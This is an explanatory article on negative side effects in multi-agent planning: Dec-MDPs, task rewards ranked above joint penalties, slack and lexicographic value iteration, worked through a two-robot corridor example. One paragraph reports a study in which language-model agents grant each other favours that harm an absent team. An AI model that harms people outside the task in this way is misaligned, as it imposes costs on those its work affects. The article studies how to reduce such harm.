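# Negative side effects in multi-agent decision problems: a task reward and a separate penalty

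## Robot teams, side effects and the decision models used to describe them

A negative side effect is an undesirable outcome of an agent's behaviour that the agent's model of its task does not describe. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, most often a robot or a program. If a robot pushes a box across a room by the fastest route and dirties a rug on the way, the dirt is a side effect because the robot's model includes time but not rugs. Some harms appear only when several agents act at once. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry shelves between two locations. Each robot's model contains everything it needs to do that job as well as possible. But when several robots carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor at once, the people who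 work there cannot get in, although a single robot would have caused no trouble.

Every robot in that warehouse is doing its job correctly, and the problem comes from how their plans combine. Describing this exactly requires a model of planning, first for one agent and then for several.

### One agent

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices whose results are partly a matter of chance. It has five ingredients:

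- a set of states $S$, each a description of the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and the shelf it is carrying;
- a set of actions $A$, such as moving one cell or standing still;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, a number that scores the action, with costs as negative numbers;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes: after $t$ steps a reward of 1 is worth $\gamma^t$.

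A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state. Its value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows the rule from then on. The value obeys a recursive equation, in which the worth of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent lands next:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

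The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total (discounted) reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if its policy would have picked another action, and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Suppose a robot needs 4 steps to bring its shelf through a corridor to the counter and 6 steps by a detour, and each step gives a reward of −1. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the Q-values at the starting point are −4 for setting off towards the corridor, −5 for waiting one step first and −6 for taking the detour. The difference between the highest Q-value and that of another action is the task reward the robot can expect to lose by choosing that action instead.

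The Markov assumption is that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that matters. The robot that waits therefore needs the time in its state as well as its position. With position alone, a fixed policy that prescribes "wait" at the starting point would prescribe it again a step later, and the robot would never leave.

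### Several agents in one problem

A decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, models $k$ agents in a single decision problem. The joint state $s$ is the list of the agents' local states $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_k$, and the joint action $a$ is the list of their local actions $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_k$. The system has a single transition function and a single reward function for the whole team. A joint policy is a list of local policies, one per agent. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, which first appeared in 2004, specify that the agents' observations together determine the full state, though no single agent need know it. Their example is two robots on a grid that cannot see each other and must meet as soon as possible. The robots can agree on a plan beforehand, but once they start moving, each has only its own observations to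 rely on.

That restriction makes the general problem NEXP-complete even for two agents, so provably no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldman and Zilberstein attribute this mainly to memory. An agent that cannot see its partners may need its entire sequence of past observations to judge what they are doing, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, their formula gives $2^{1024}$ candidate policies for one agent. An agent with two local states that needed only its current state and the time step to choose an action would have $2^{20}$, about a million.

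The joint state space is a separate difficulty because it can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) notes. On a 20 by 20 grid, one robot has 400 possible positions, two robots have 160,000 possible combinations of positions, and three have 64 million.

### When the joint problem splits

Two conditions remove most of the difficulty. Under transition independence, each agent's next local state depends only on its own local state and its own action:

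$$T(\hat{s}_i' \mid s, a, s_{-i}') = T_i(\hat{s}_i' \mid \hat{s}_i, \hat{a}_i) \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

The symbol $s_{-i}'$ stands for the next local states of all the other agents. The right side omits it and everything else that concerns those agents. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) expresses the same condition by setting the probability of a joint move equal to the product of the probabilities of the local moves.

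Under reward independence, each agent earns a reward that depends only on its own state and action, and the team's reward is the sum:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_{i} R_i(\hat{s}_i, \hat{a}_i, \hat{s}_i')$$

Why these two suffice takes only a few lines to show. The value of a joint policy $\vec{\pi} = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k)$ is the expected discounted sum of the team's rewards. Replace the team's reward by the sum over agents, and change the order of the two sums:

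$$V^{\vec{\pi}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i R_i\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i\Big] = \sum_i V_i^{\pi_i}(\hat{s}_i)$$

The first two steps need reward independence. The last needs transition independence, which means that what happens to agent $i$, and therefore the reward it earns, depends on $\pi_i$ and on no other agent's policy. A sum whose terms share no variables is largest when each term is largest, so each agent can solve its own small MDP, and the $k$ solutions together form an optimal joint policy. A central planner that sees the whole warehouse could do no better, because robot 2's position does not affect the reward robot 1 can earn. For 25 robots on the 400-cell grid, this replaces one problem with $400^{25}$ joint positions with 25 problems of 400 positions each.

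*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) also requires that each agent fully observe its own local state and that its observations not depend on what the others do. Features such as the weather or the time may affect every agent, provided that no agent affects them, so every robot's state can include a common clock without breaking independence. The paper's definition of reward independence covers any team reward that rises exactly when an agent's own reward rises, not only the sum of the agents' rewards, although the short derivation above relies on the sum.

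When all the conditions hold, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to P-complete, the same as an ordinary MDP. If any condition fails, the problem is no longer guaranteed to split into separate single-agent problems. Goldman and Zilberstein show that with independent transitions and observations, but an arbitrary team reward, the problem is NP-complete. This is much easier than NEXP-complete, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

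Becker and colleagues studied this middle case. Their example is a team of planetary rovers that explore neighbouring areas and cannot affect each other's movements. If two rovers both run an experiment at a site on the border, the second result adds little to the first, so together the results are worth less to ground control than the sum of their separate values. The team's reward therefore has a local part for each rover and a joint part that depends on what several of them did. Robots that block a corridor together have the same reward structure, with a penalty in the joint part. Their tasks still satisfy both independence conditions, although the penalty does not.

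Transition independence can also fail, and often does in physical settings. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two rovers pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides, where each rover's next position depends on the other's push. The assumption can still hold if the map is coarse enough. Becker and colleagues apply it to unmanned aircraft on a grid where each square represents a mile of airspace, so many aircraft can share a square without getting in each other's way. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* relaxes the assumption by letting agents influence each other's transitions up to a fixed bound. Rustagi and Saisubramanian keep the strict version for their warehouse, in effect assuming that robots in a corridor can obstruct people but not one another.

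### From one agent's side effects to joint ones

Research on side effects under that name effectively began with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). In the paper's example, a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance.

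Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task. Designers find the first part comparatively easy to specify, since the task is why they are building the agent. The second is harder because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong. Much of the work after 2016 therefore tried to approximate it with impact measures, which penalise large changes to the environment in general.

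Another line of work let the agent learn about particular harms after deployment. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) collect cases that no designer had foreseen. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. The seagull case matters for the definition of a side effect because it shows that one can occur even when the objective is correct. People do want cars to avoid obstacles, but these cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds. For harms that are not safety-critical, the researchers favour leaving the task model unchanged and adding a separate penalty function learned from feedback.

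Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) then formally defined negative side effects in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. They define a negative side effect as an event that occurs with some probability when an agent follows a particular trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, in a given environment. The example of the box and the rug fits this definition well because the box's route determines whether the rug gets dirty.

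In the corridor example, a robot's path blocks people only if another robot is there at the same time, so one robot's trajectory alone can't determine whether harm occurs. Treating the second robot as part of the first one's environment would ignore the fact that it also chooses its path, and that changing either path would remove the problem. Earlier research offered little help with such cases. Amodei and colleagues discussed other agents mainly as parties whose interests a side effect might damage, similar to what economists call negative externalities. According to Rustagi and Saisubramanian, most later work either dealt with a single agent or treated the others as part of the environment.

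Research on side effects extended to teams in 2024 with *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues. The paper assumes that each agent can perform its task optimally in isolation, but may have been trained without considering how the agents interact. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider only the case where agents cause no side effects, or negligible ones, on their own and the harm comes from their joint behaviour. Their model, the multi-agent side effects MDP (MASE-MDP), is a Dec-MDP with a task reward, a separate joint penalty and a rule that gives the task priority.

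The problem also arises among software agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents that run on large language models can grant each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also granted fewer favours overall, with the rate falling from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the agents that had asked for help fell by the same amount. Some of the reduction in harm therefore came from helping less. A penalty for side effects can reduce task performance even when it works as intended, so anyone designing a model with both a task reward and a penalty has to decide how much task performance to give up for fewer side effects.

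### Two robots and one corridor

A scaled-down version of the warehouse, with invented numbers, is enough to make most of the disputes about such models concrete. Two robots each carry a large shelf to a counter, and the short way leads through a corridor one cell long. Each robot has three options:

- go through the corridor at once, which takes 4 steps;
- wait one step and then go through, which takes 5;
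- take a detour that avoids the corridor, which takes 6.

Each step gives a robot a reward of −1, without discounting, and the task reward $R_1$ is the sum of the two robots' rewards. The robots start at the same moment and at the same distance from the corridor, and each spends exactly one step inside. The corridor fits both shelves side by side, so neither robot ever delays the other and transition independence holds. But two shelves leave no room for a person, so the joint penalty $R_N$ is 10 if both robots are in the corridor at once and 0 otherwise. The penalty is non-negative, and lower is better.

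| One robot | The other robot | Steps in total | Task reward $R_1$ | Together in the corridor? | Joint penalty $R_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes at once | goes at once | 4 + 4 = 8 | −8 | yes | 10 |
| goes at once | waits, then goes | 4 + 5 = 9 | −9 | no | 0 |
| goes at once | takes the detour | 4 + 6 = 10 | −10 | no | 0 |
| waits, then goes | waits, then goes | 5 + 5 = 10 | −10 | yes | 10 |
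| waits, then goes | takes the detour | 5 + 6 = 11 | −11 | no | 0 |
| takes the detour | takes the detour | 6 + 6 = 12 | −12 | no | 0 |

The robots are interchangeable, so these six rows cover all nine combinations. Under the 2020 survey's classification, this side effect is mild, reversible and avoidable, and it does not prevent either robot from finishing its task.

The first row shows the result when each robot solves its own MDP. Going at once is the best choice for each robot, whatever the other does, and the task-only policy, which ignores side effects, prescribes the same action. If only one robot waited a step, the corridor would be clear, but if both wait, they meet inside it one step later and the team has spent two extra steps for the same penalty. Only the detour is certain to keep a robot out of the other's way, and it is the slowest of the three options.

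## Two reward functions with the task placed first

When both robots in the corridor follow their task-only policies, the team earns the best possible task reward, −8, but incurs a joint penalty of 10. Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shlomo Zilberstein, Moumita Choudhury and Pulkit Rustagi developed the task-first position in overlapping groups. They attribute the harm to missing information, as in the seagull case. They leave the task reward unchanged and rank the joint penalty below it, so the team may reduce the penalty only in ways that keep its task performance at or near the optimum.

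This ranking is called a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first. Under a strict lexicographic order, the penalty would matter only in choosing between policies with exactly equal task value. The models therefore allow a limited loss of task value, called the slack. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib added such an order to the single-agent MDP in 2015, and the two multi-agent models of 2024 extend their work.

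### The MASE-MDP

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) defines the multi-agent side effects MDP as a tuple $M = \langle \mathcal{A}, S, A, T, \mathbf{R}, o \rangle$. The agents $\mathcal{A}$, joint states $S$, joint actions $A$ and transition function $T$ are those of any Dec-MDP, while $\mathbf{R}$ and $o$ are specific to this model. $\mathbf{R} = [R_1, R_N]$ is a pair of functions, the task reward $R_1$ and the joint penalty $R_N$, both defined on joint states and actions. The objectives $o = [o_1, o_2]$ are to complete the assigned tasks ($o_1$) and to minimise side effects ($o_2$), and $o_1 \succ o_2$ means that $o_1$ has priority.

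The model also requires transition independence and an independent task reward, but $R_N$ need not be independent. For the two robots with shelves, each robot's local state consists of its position, the time and the size of its shelf.

To specify what the penalty may depend on, Rustagi and Saisubramanian sort the features of a state into three kinds. Local features, such as a robot's coordinates, belong to one agent. Static global features, such as ocean currents, affect all agents, but no agent can change them. Dynamic global features describe parts of the shared environment that the agents do change, such as the locations and sizes of the shelves they move. The penalty is a function $\Omega$ of the dynamic global features alone:

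$$R_N(s) = \Omega(\vec{f}_{gd})$$

Although the general definition lets $R_N$ depend on actions as well, the version they solve looks only at the state. In their experiments it takes a logarithmic form. For each feature $d$ and each value $k$ of that feature (here $k$ is a value, not the number of agents), they count the robots $N_k$ that have it and add up

$$R_N(s) = \sum_{d} \sum_{k \in d} \beta_k \log(\alpha_d N_k + 1)$$

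where $\beta_k$ sets how serious that value is and $\alpha_d$ how quickly the penalty responds to more robots. The logarithm makes the penalty level off, since an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes matters worse. With $\beta_k = 10$, $\alpha_d = 1$ and natural logarithms, two robots with large shelves contribute about 11, ten contribute 24.0 and eleven contribute 24.9.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian write an agent's state as its own local features together with the global ones. Taken literally, this puts the location of robot 2's shelf into robot 1's state, so robot 2 could change robot 1's state by moving, and transition independence would fail. Becker and colleagues rule this out by letting agents share only features that none of them can affect. The warehouse experiments appear to follow this stricter rule, because each robot's state includes the size and status of its own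 shelf but not of any other robot's.

### A penalty on small groups

Choudhury and colleagues call their model a lexicographic Dec-MDP. It has the same two functions in the same order, and each agent has its own slack. The main difference lies in the penalty, which is a sum over groups of agents:

$$R_N(s,a) = \sum_{l} R_l(s_l, a_l)$$

Each $l$ is a group whose members can cause harm together, and $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of those members only. The designers supply an interaction graph that records the groups. In the main example, four robots push boxes in four rooms. Some floor surfaces are noisy, and when robots in adjacent rooms push boxes across them at the same time, the noise is a nuisance and incurs a penalty of 10. Robots in rooms further apart never appear in the same term. A second example resembles the blocked corridor. When more than one painting robot enters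 a narrow corridor, the penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby.

One penalty depends on states and the other on actions, but this difference is often minor because a designer can record an activity in the state. The box-pushing robots' state, for example, already includes whether the robot is pushing a box. The choice between counting robots and listing groups matters more. Suppose every pair of robots in a corridor adds a penalty of 10. Two robots then incur 10, three incur 30 because they form three pairs, and ten incur 450. To make the total level off, the designer would have to add correction terms for larger groups, up to a group that contains the whole team. The logarithmic penalty levels off without such terms, but it does not depend on which robots are involved, whereas a sum over groups can penalize two neighbours that disturb each other without penalizing two others that do not.

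Small groups also save space. If each robot has 400 positions and five actions, it has 2,000 combinations, so a penalty table for two robots has 4 million entries and one for three robots has 8 billion. If 25 robots work in a row of rooms and only neighbours interact, 24 tables of 4 million entries are enough, whereas a single table for all 25 would need about $3 \times 10^{82}$ entries. The same choice arises in earlier research on decentralised planning. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* contrasts network-distributed models, which attach rewards to sets of agents, with transition-independent Dec-MDPs, which are more general because they allow one reward for all agents.

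### What the assumptions do

| Assumption | MASE-MDP | Lexicographic Dec-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only policies cause no harm in isolation | yes, or only negligible harm | yes |
| The agents do not know the penalty beforehand | yes | yes |
| Harm is undesirable but not catastrophic | yes, and it does not interfere with the tasks | yes |
| Harm follows at once | not listed, but built into the penalty | yes |
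| Few agents take part in any one harm | no | yes |

The task-only policies are an acceptable starting point because each robot is assumed to cause no harm in isolation. Single-agent methods could already have corrected a robot that dirties rugs on its own, so the team model only has to address harm that comes from combining policies. But the assumption covers only the task-only policies. A robot that leaves its usual route to clear the corridor might cross a rug, and neither model rules this out.

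The logarithmic penalty also fits the assumption poorly. A single robot causes no trouble in the corridor example, but when $N_k = 1$ the penalty is $\beta_k \log(\alpha_d + 1)$, which is more than zero. Since the curve flattens as robots are added, one robot incurs more than half the penalty of two, whatever the value of $\alpha_d$. With the numbers used above, a single robot with a large shelf incurs a penalty of 6.9 and a pair incurs 11.0.

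Both methods start from finished task policies and add the penalty afterwards because the agents do not know about the penalty. If the designers had known of the harm at the start, they could have planned for the whole team at once. The box-pushing robots could not represent the cause of the noise because their states do not include the type of floor, so the penalty has to come from outside the agents' models. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a central program, the metareasoner, which monitors the team and has access to the penalty function. Choudhury and colleagues use a simulator that learns the penalty from people's approval or disapproval.

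Ranking the task first assumes that harm is not catastrophic. A team that puts its tasks first will leave some harm in place whenever avoiding it would reduce task value by more than the slack allows, however large the penalty is. That may be tolerable for a blocked corridor, but not for a blocked emergency exit, and catastrophic harm is the main argument for the opposite order. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that side effects do not interfere with the tasks, so $T$ and $R_1$ are the same whether or not harm occurs. This assumption would fail if the workers shut out of the corridor were the ones who restocked the shelves, because blocking it would eventually slow down every robot, and one robot's route would then affect another's task reward.

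$R_N$ can be a function of the present state and action because harm is assumed to be immediate. If a floor cracked only after thousands of crossings, the model would need a running record of the wear. Every robot adds to that wear, so the record could not belong to any one robot's local state without breaking transition independence. Rustagi and Saisubramanian do not list this assumption, but computing the penalty from current features has the same effect. In one of their test problems, underwater robots carry chemical samples past coral. The penalty applies when several robots with samples are near the coral, not when the coral dies.

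The last assumption, that few agents take part in any one harm, keeps the groups in the interaction graph small and their tables manageable. It suits noise between adjacent rooms, but is much less suited to a single corridor that every robot in the warehouse uses, because any subset of the team can cause the harm there.

### What separation leaves independent

The task half of either model satisfies both independence conditions, so it still splits into one problem per agent. The expected penalty does not, because each of its terms depends on the joint state and action:

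$$V_N^{\vec{\pi}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_N(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The corridor example shows the difference from the point of view of one robot:

| Robot 1 | Its own task reward | Penalty if robot 2 goes at once | Penalty if robot 2 waits | Penalty if robot 2 takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes at once | −4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| waits, then goes | −5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| takes the detour | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

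Robot 1's values in the task column do not depend on robot 2. In the penalty columns, going immediately is robot 1's worst choice if robot 2 also goes immediately, but as good as any other if robot 2 waits. So robot 1 needs to take robot 2 into account only because of the penalty.

Choudhury and colleagues point out that, with this approach, designers who discover a side effect in robots already at work need not suspend operations and redesign the task reward, which could require extensive testing. The designers can reuse the task values that each robot has already computed. If someone later widens the corridor or reports a new nuisance, only $R_N$ changes. The robots' behaviour still changes, since a robot that now waits no longer follows its task-only policy, but designers can measure how much task value the new policy gives up compared with the old one. Not every robot needs a new policy.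 In their main comparisons, Rustagi and Saisubramanian updated only the half of the team with the largest shares of blame.

### How hard the joint half is

Without any independence, a designer would face the general Dec-MDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, first version 2000) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for three or more agents and a fixed number of steps. Becker and colleagues credit a longer 2002 version with extending the result to two agents.

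The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a coordination problem. The puzzle is to determine whether tiles of given types can cover an $n$ by $n$ grid when rules restrict which types may be neighbours. In the corresponding decision problem, the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each of two agents. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its position. The team receives 0 if the two tiles obey the rules and −1 if they do not. The team's expected reward is 0 only if both agents follow the same complete, legal tiling, agreed beforehand. For $n = 1{,}024$, picking the two positions takes only 40 random bits, but each agent's policy must specify more than a million tiles.

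In a Dec-MDP, the agents' observations together must determine the state, but some of the state is hidden from both of these agents. Bernstein and colleagues meet this requirement by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but cannot act. They conclude that solving the problem most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Approximation does not help in general either. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the optimum is still in the NEXP class.

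A joint penalty poses a similar coordination problem, because it depends on how the agents' choices combine, and the agents cannot see each other's choices. The problem is easier here because the agents' transitions and observations are independent. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that an agent under these conditions needs to know only its current local state and the time, since its past observations reveal nothing further about the others. Its policy is then a table of modest size, with 20,000 entries for a grid of 400 cells and 50 time steps. Computing the value of a complete set of these tables takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Finding the best set is hard because, with five actions, each agent has $5^{20{,}000}$ possible tables. Older results by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even a simple decentralised decision problem is NP-hard when one agent has at least two actions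 and the other at least three. Together, these bounds make the problem with a joint reward NP-complete.

The result carries over to a model with two reward functions. Deciding whether some joint policy has a task value of at least $K$ and an expected penalty of at most $L$ is in NP, because anyone can check both numbers for a proposed policy. It is also NP-hard, because setting every task reward to zero leaves an ordinary problem with one joint objective. Minimizing the penalty therefore remains hard in the worst case, even when the task is ranked first.

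Communication can partly reduce this difficulty. Goldman and Zilberstein note that if the agents could share all their observations at every step for free, the team would face an ordinary MDP over joint states. It could be solved in time polynomial in the number of joint states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Choudhury and colleagues apply the idea on a small scale by letting each agent observe its neighbours' states.

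### The reasons for a ranking

A designer who keeps the task reward and the penalty as separate functions can either rank them or add them with a weight when choosing a policy. In the workshop version of their paper, Choudhury and colleagues give three reasons for ranking them: it guarantees near-optimal performance on the task, it works when the objectives are in incomparable units, and the designer does not have to tune weights.

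The guarantee holds however large the penalty is. If the two robots may lose one step between them, their task reward will be at least −9, whether the penalty for a blocked corridor is 10 or 10,000. If the team instead maximised $R_1 - R_N$, it would take up to ten extra steps to avoid a penalty of 10, and up to ten thousand to avoid a penalty of 10,000. A warehouse operator who ranks the task first can therefore promise a delivery time without knowing what penalties people will later report.

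No similar limit applies to the harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that side effects may remain even after every agent has updated its policy, because avoiding them may be impossible while completing the tasks optimally. They regard this as a characteristic of the problem, not a limitation of their algorithm, but it is equally a consequence of ranking the task first. If the two robots may not lose even one step, both must go at once and the penalty stays at 10, although waiting a single step would remove it.

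The task reward counts steps and the penalty measures inconvenience to people, so adding them requires someone to decide how many steps a blocked corridor is worth. Ranking the task first avoids adding them. Multiplying every penalty by a thousand would not change which of the policies acceptable for the task has the lowest expected penalty. But someone still has to compare side effects within the penalty. Here, someone had to decide that congestion near a person, at 10, is twice as bad as congestion in an empty corridor, at 5. If the robots also made noise, someone would have to place noise on that scale too.

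Designers usually find a weight by training the agents, inspecting their behaviour, adjusting the weight and training again. Choudhury and colleagues argue that this scales badly to teams, and the logarithmic penalty shows one way it can. With $\alpha_d = 1$, removing one of two robots from a corridor lowers the penalty by $0.41\beta_k$, but removing one of eleven lowers it by only $0.087\beta_k$. A weight just large enough to make one robot of a pair step aside would have to be almost five times as large to have the same effect on one robot in a group of eleven. The ranking needs no such weight, though the designer must still choose the slack.

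Rustagi and Saisubramanian add that a ranking is more intuitive, and that many real problems have an inherent order of objectives. That order can depend on the situation. Rustagi (2025), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, describes a semi-autonomous car that puts pedestrian safety first in urban areas but ranks it below avoiding uneven road surfaces in a construction zone. He calls such situations contexts and gives each one its own order of objectives. He also describes the side-effect problem this way, with one context for completing tasks and another for the conditions under which side effects occur, and still lists executing the tasks efficiently as the first objective. A warehouse could use the same approach to rank avoiding side effects first in corridors that people use and tasks first everywhere else.

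## How the task-first order settles a conflict

Suppose robot 2 goes through the corridor immediately. Under a strict lexicographic order with the task first, robot 1 must do the same and incur the penalty of 10, even if waiting would take only a thousandth of a step longer.

Such a preference breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be 4 steps without a penalty, B 4 steps with a penalty of 10, and C 5 steps without a penalty. A strict task-first order ranks them A, B, C. A for certain is better than B, and any lottery with some chance of C is worse than B because it takes more than 4 steps on average. No lottery between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava,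 Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from Hausner's result that dropping continuity leads to utilities that are ordered lists of numbers, compared lexicographically.

### Slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict order too rigid for many problems, since it would forbid accepting a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. They therefore allow some slack $\delta \ge 0$, measured in the same units as the task reward. In their driving example, a car may take a route up to 10 seconds slower than the fastest one to use more roads where it can drive itself.

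For robot 1, without discounting, the options open up one at a time:

| Slack δ | Robot 1 may | Lowest penalty if robot 2 goes at once | Lowest expected penalty if robot 2 is equally likely to go or to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go at once | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | go at once or wait | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | go at once, wait or take the detour | 0 | 0 |

The second unit of slack helps only when robot 1 does not know what robot 2 will do. If it does know, waiting and taking the detour both reduce the penalty to 0. Saisubramanian and colleagues break such ties in favour of the task, so robot 1 would wait.

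Slack is measured from the best available option, whereas a threshold is fixed. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) compares a traveller who wants to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible trip with one who wants to arrive within 30 minutes. The first request can always be met, but the second may be impossible. With slack, however, a new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable. Suppose someone opens a 3-step route on which a robot would block people, at a penalty of 10. With a slack of 1, robot 1 may now take at most 4 steps, so it can no longer wait and then use the corridor, and the lowest penalty rises from 0 to 10. Under a deadline of 5 steps, the robot could still wait and cause no harm.

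### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray and colleagues solve the model with lexicographic value iteration (LVI), which works through the objectives in order. With a task and a penalty, LVI has three stages.

LVI first solves the task alone by ordinary value iteration. It starts from a guess for the value of every state, replaces each guess with the highest Q-value in that state, and repeats until the values barely change. This gives the task Q-value $Q_1(s,a)$ of every action in every state.

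It then goes through the states and removes the actions that cost the task too much:

$$A_2(s) = \Big\{a \in A : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta \Big\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

The local slack $\eta$ is the most that a single action may lose compared with the best action in the same state. The best action loses nothing, so every state keeps at least one action and LVI can always return a policy.

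Finally, LVI runs value iteration again, this time minimising the penalty over the remaining actions:

$$V_N(s) \leftarrow \min_{a \in A_2(s)} \Big[ R_N(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_N(s') \Big]$$

With more than two objectives, LVI would filter the actions again after each stage. On road maps of ten cities, Wray and colleagues found that LVI took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a single weighted reward.

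The formula for $\eta$ comes from a worst case. Suppose a robot loses the full $\eta$ with every action it ever takes. Discounting shrinks the later losses, and the total is a geometric series:

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} = \delta$$

Wray and colleagues prove that, with this choice of $\eta$, the final policy's task value is at most $\delta$ below the optimum. The bound holds from every state, so a robot that ends up off its usual route by chance is within $\delta$ of the best it could do from there. The bound requires a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, the formula gives $\eta = 0$ for any finite $\delta$, and LVI follows the strict order.

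Wray and colleagues also prove that LVI converges, meaning that its values settle on a unique answer. With one ranking for all states, as in the MASE-MDP, this follows from the usual argument for value iteration, in which each update shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$. If the ranking varies by region, as in a warehouse where avoiding side effects comes first only in corridors that people use, the values in one region depend on those in the others. Because the regions have different objectives, an update in one can disturb the values in the rest. The proof for this case assumes that the region with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. Wray and colleagues expect this to hold in some problems with a goal, because the regions without the goal depend on the one that contains it.

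There may be no fixed set of weights that reproduces the policy LVI finds. The proof uses four states, with one objective ranked first in two of them and the other ranked first in the remaining two. One pair needs weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the other needs the reverse. Since this example relies on a ranking that changes from state to state, it does not show that weights fail when the task comes first in every state.

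### A single wait under the local rule

LVI's guarantee makes it extremely conservative. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the fourth step of a trip adds about −0.86 to the task value and the fifth about −0.81. The four-step direct route has a task value of −3.71. Waiting adds a fifth step, and the detour adds a fifth and a sixth.

| Robot 1 | Discounted task value | Loss compared with going at once | Smallest δ at which LVI allows it |
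|---|---|---|---|
| goes at once | −3.71 | 0 | 0 |
| waits, then goes | −4.52 | 0.81 | 16.3 |
| takes the detour | −5.30 | 1.59 | 31.8 |

With a slack of 2, the local slack is $0.05 \times 2 = 0.10$. LVI removes the option of waiting because it loses 0.81 in a single action, although the whole trip would lose only that much of the 2 units allowed. Robot 1 goes at once and the corridor is blocked. To make LVI keep the option of waiting, the designer would have to set $\delta$ to about 16.3, more than four times the discounted cost of the whole task.

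That number is the extra loss from never reaching the counter. A robot that never got there would lose 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 20, which is 16.3 more than it would lose on the direct route. LVI therefore allows even one wait only if the slack is large enough to cover never finishing the task, and with that much slack the guarantee is empty. One wait requires this much slack because the rule treats each state separately. If waiting is acceptable at the start, it is just as acceptable one step later, when the robot is still in the same place, so the robot could keep waiting and never reach the counter.

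Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the bound in practice, for instance by setting $\eta$ directly to 0.82. Tercan and Prabhu think the slacks covered by a proof are generally too tight to express what users want. They also cite Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, who reported later in 2015 that LVI can still be useful if the designer ignores the bound, though its guarantee no longer applies.

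### A limit on the whole run

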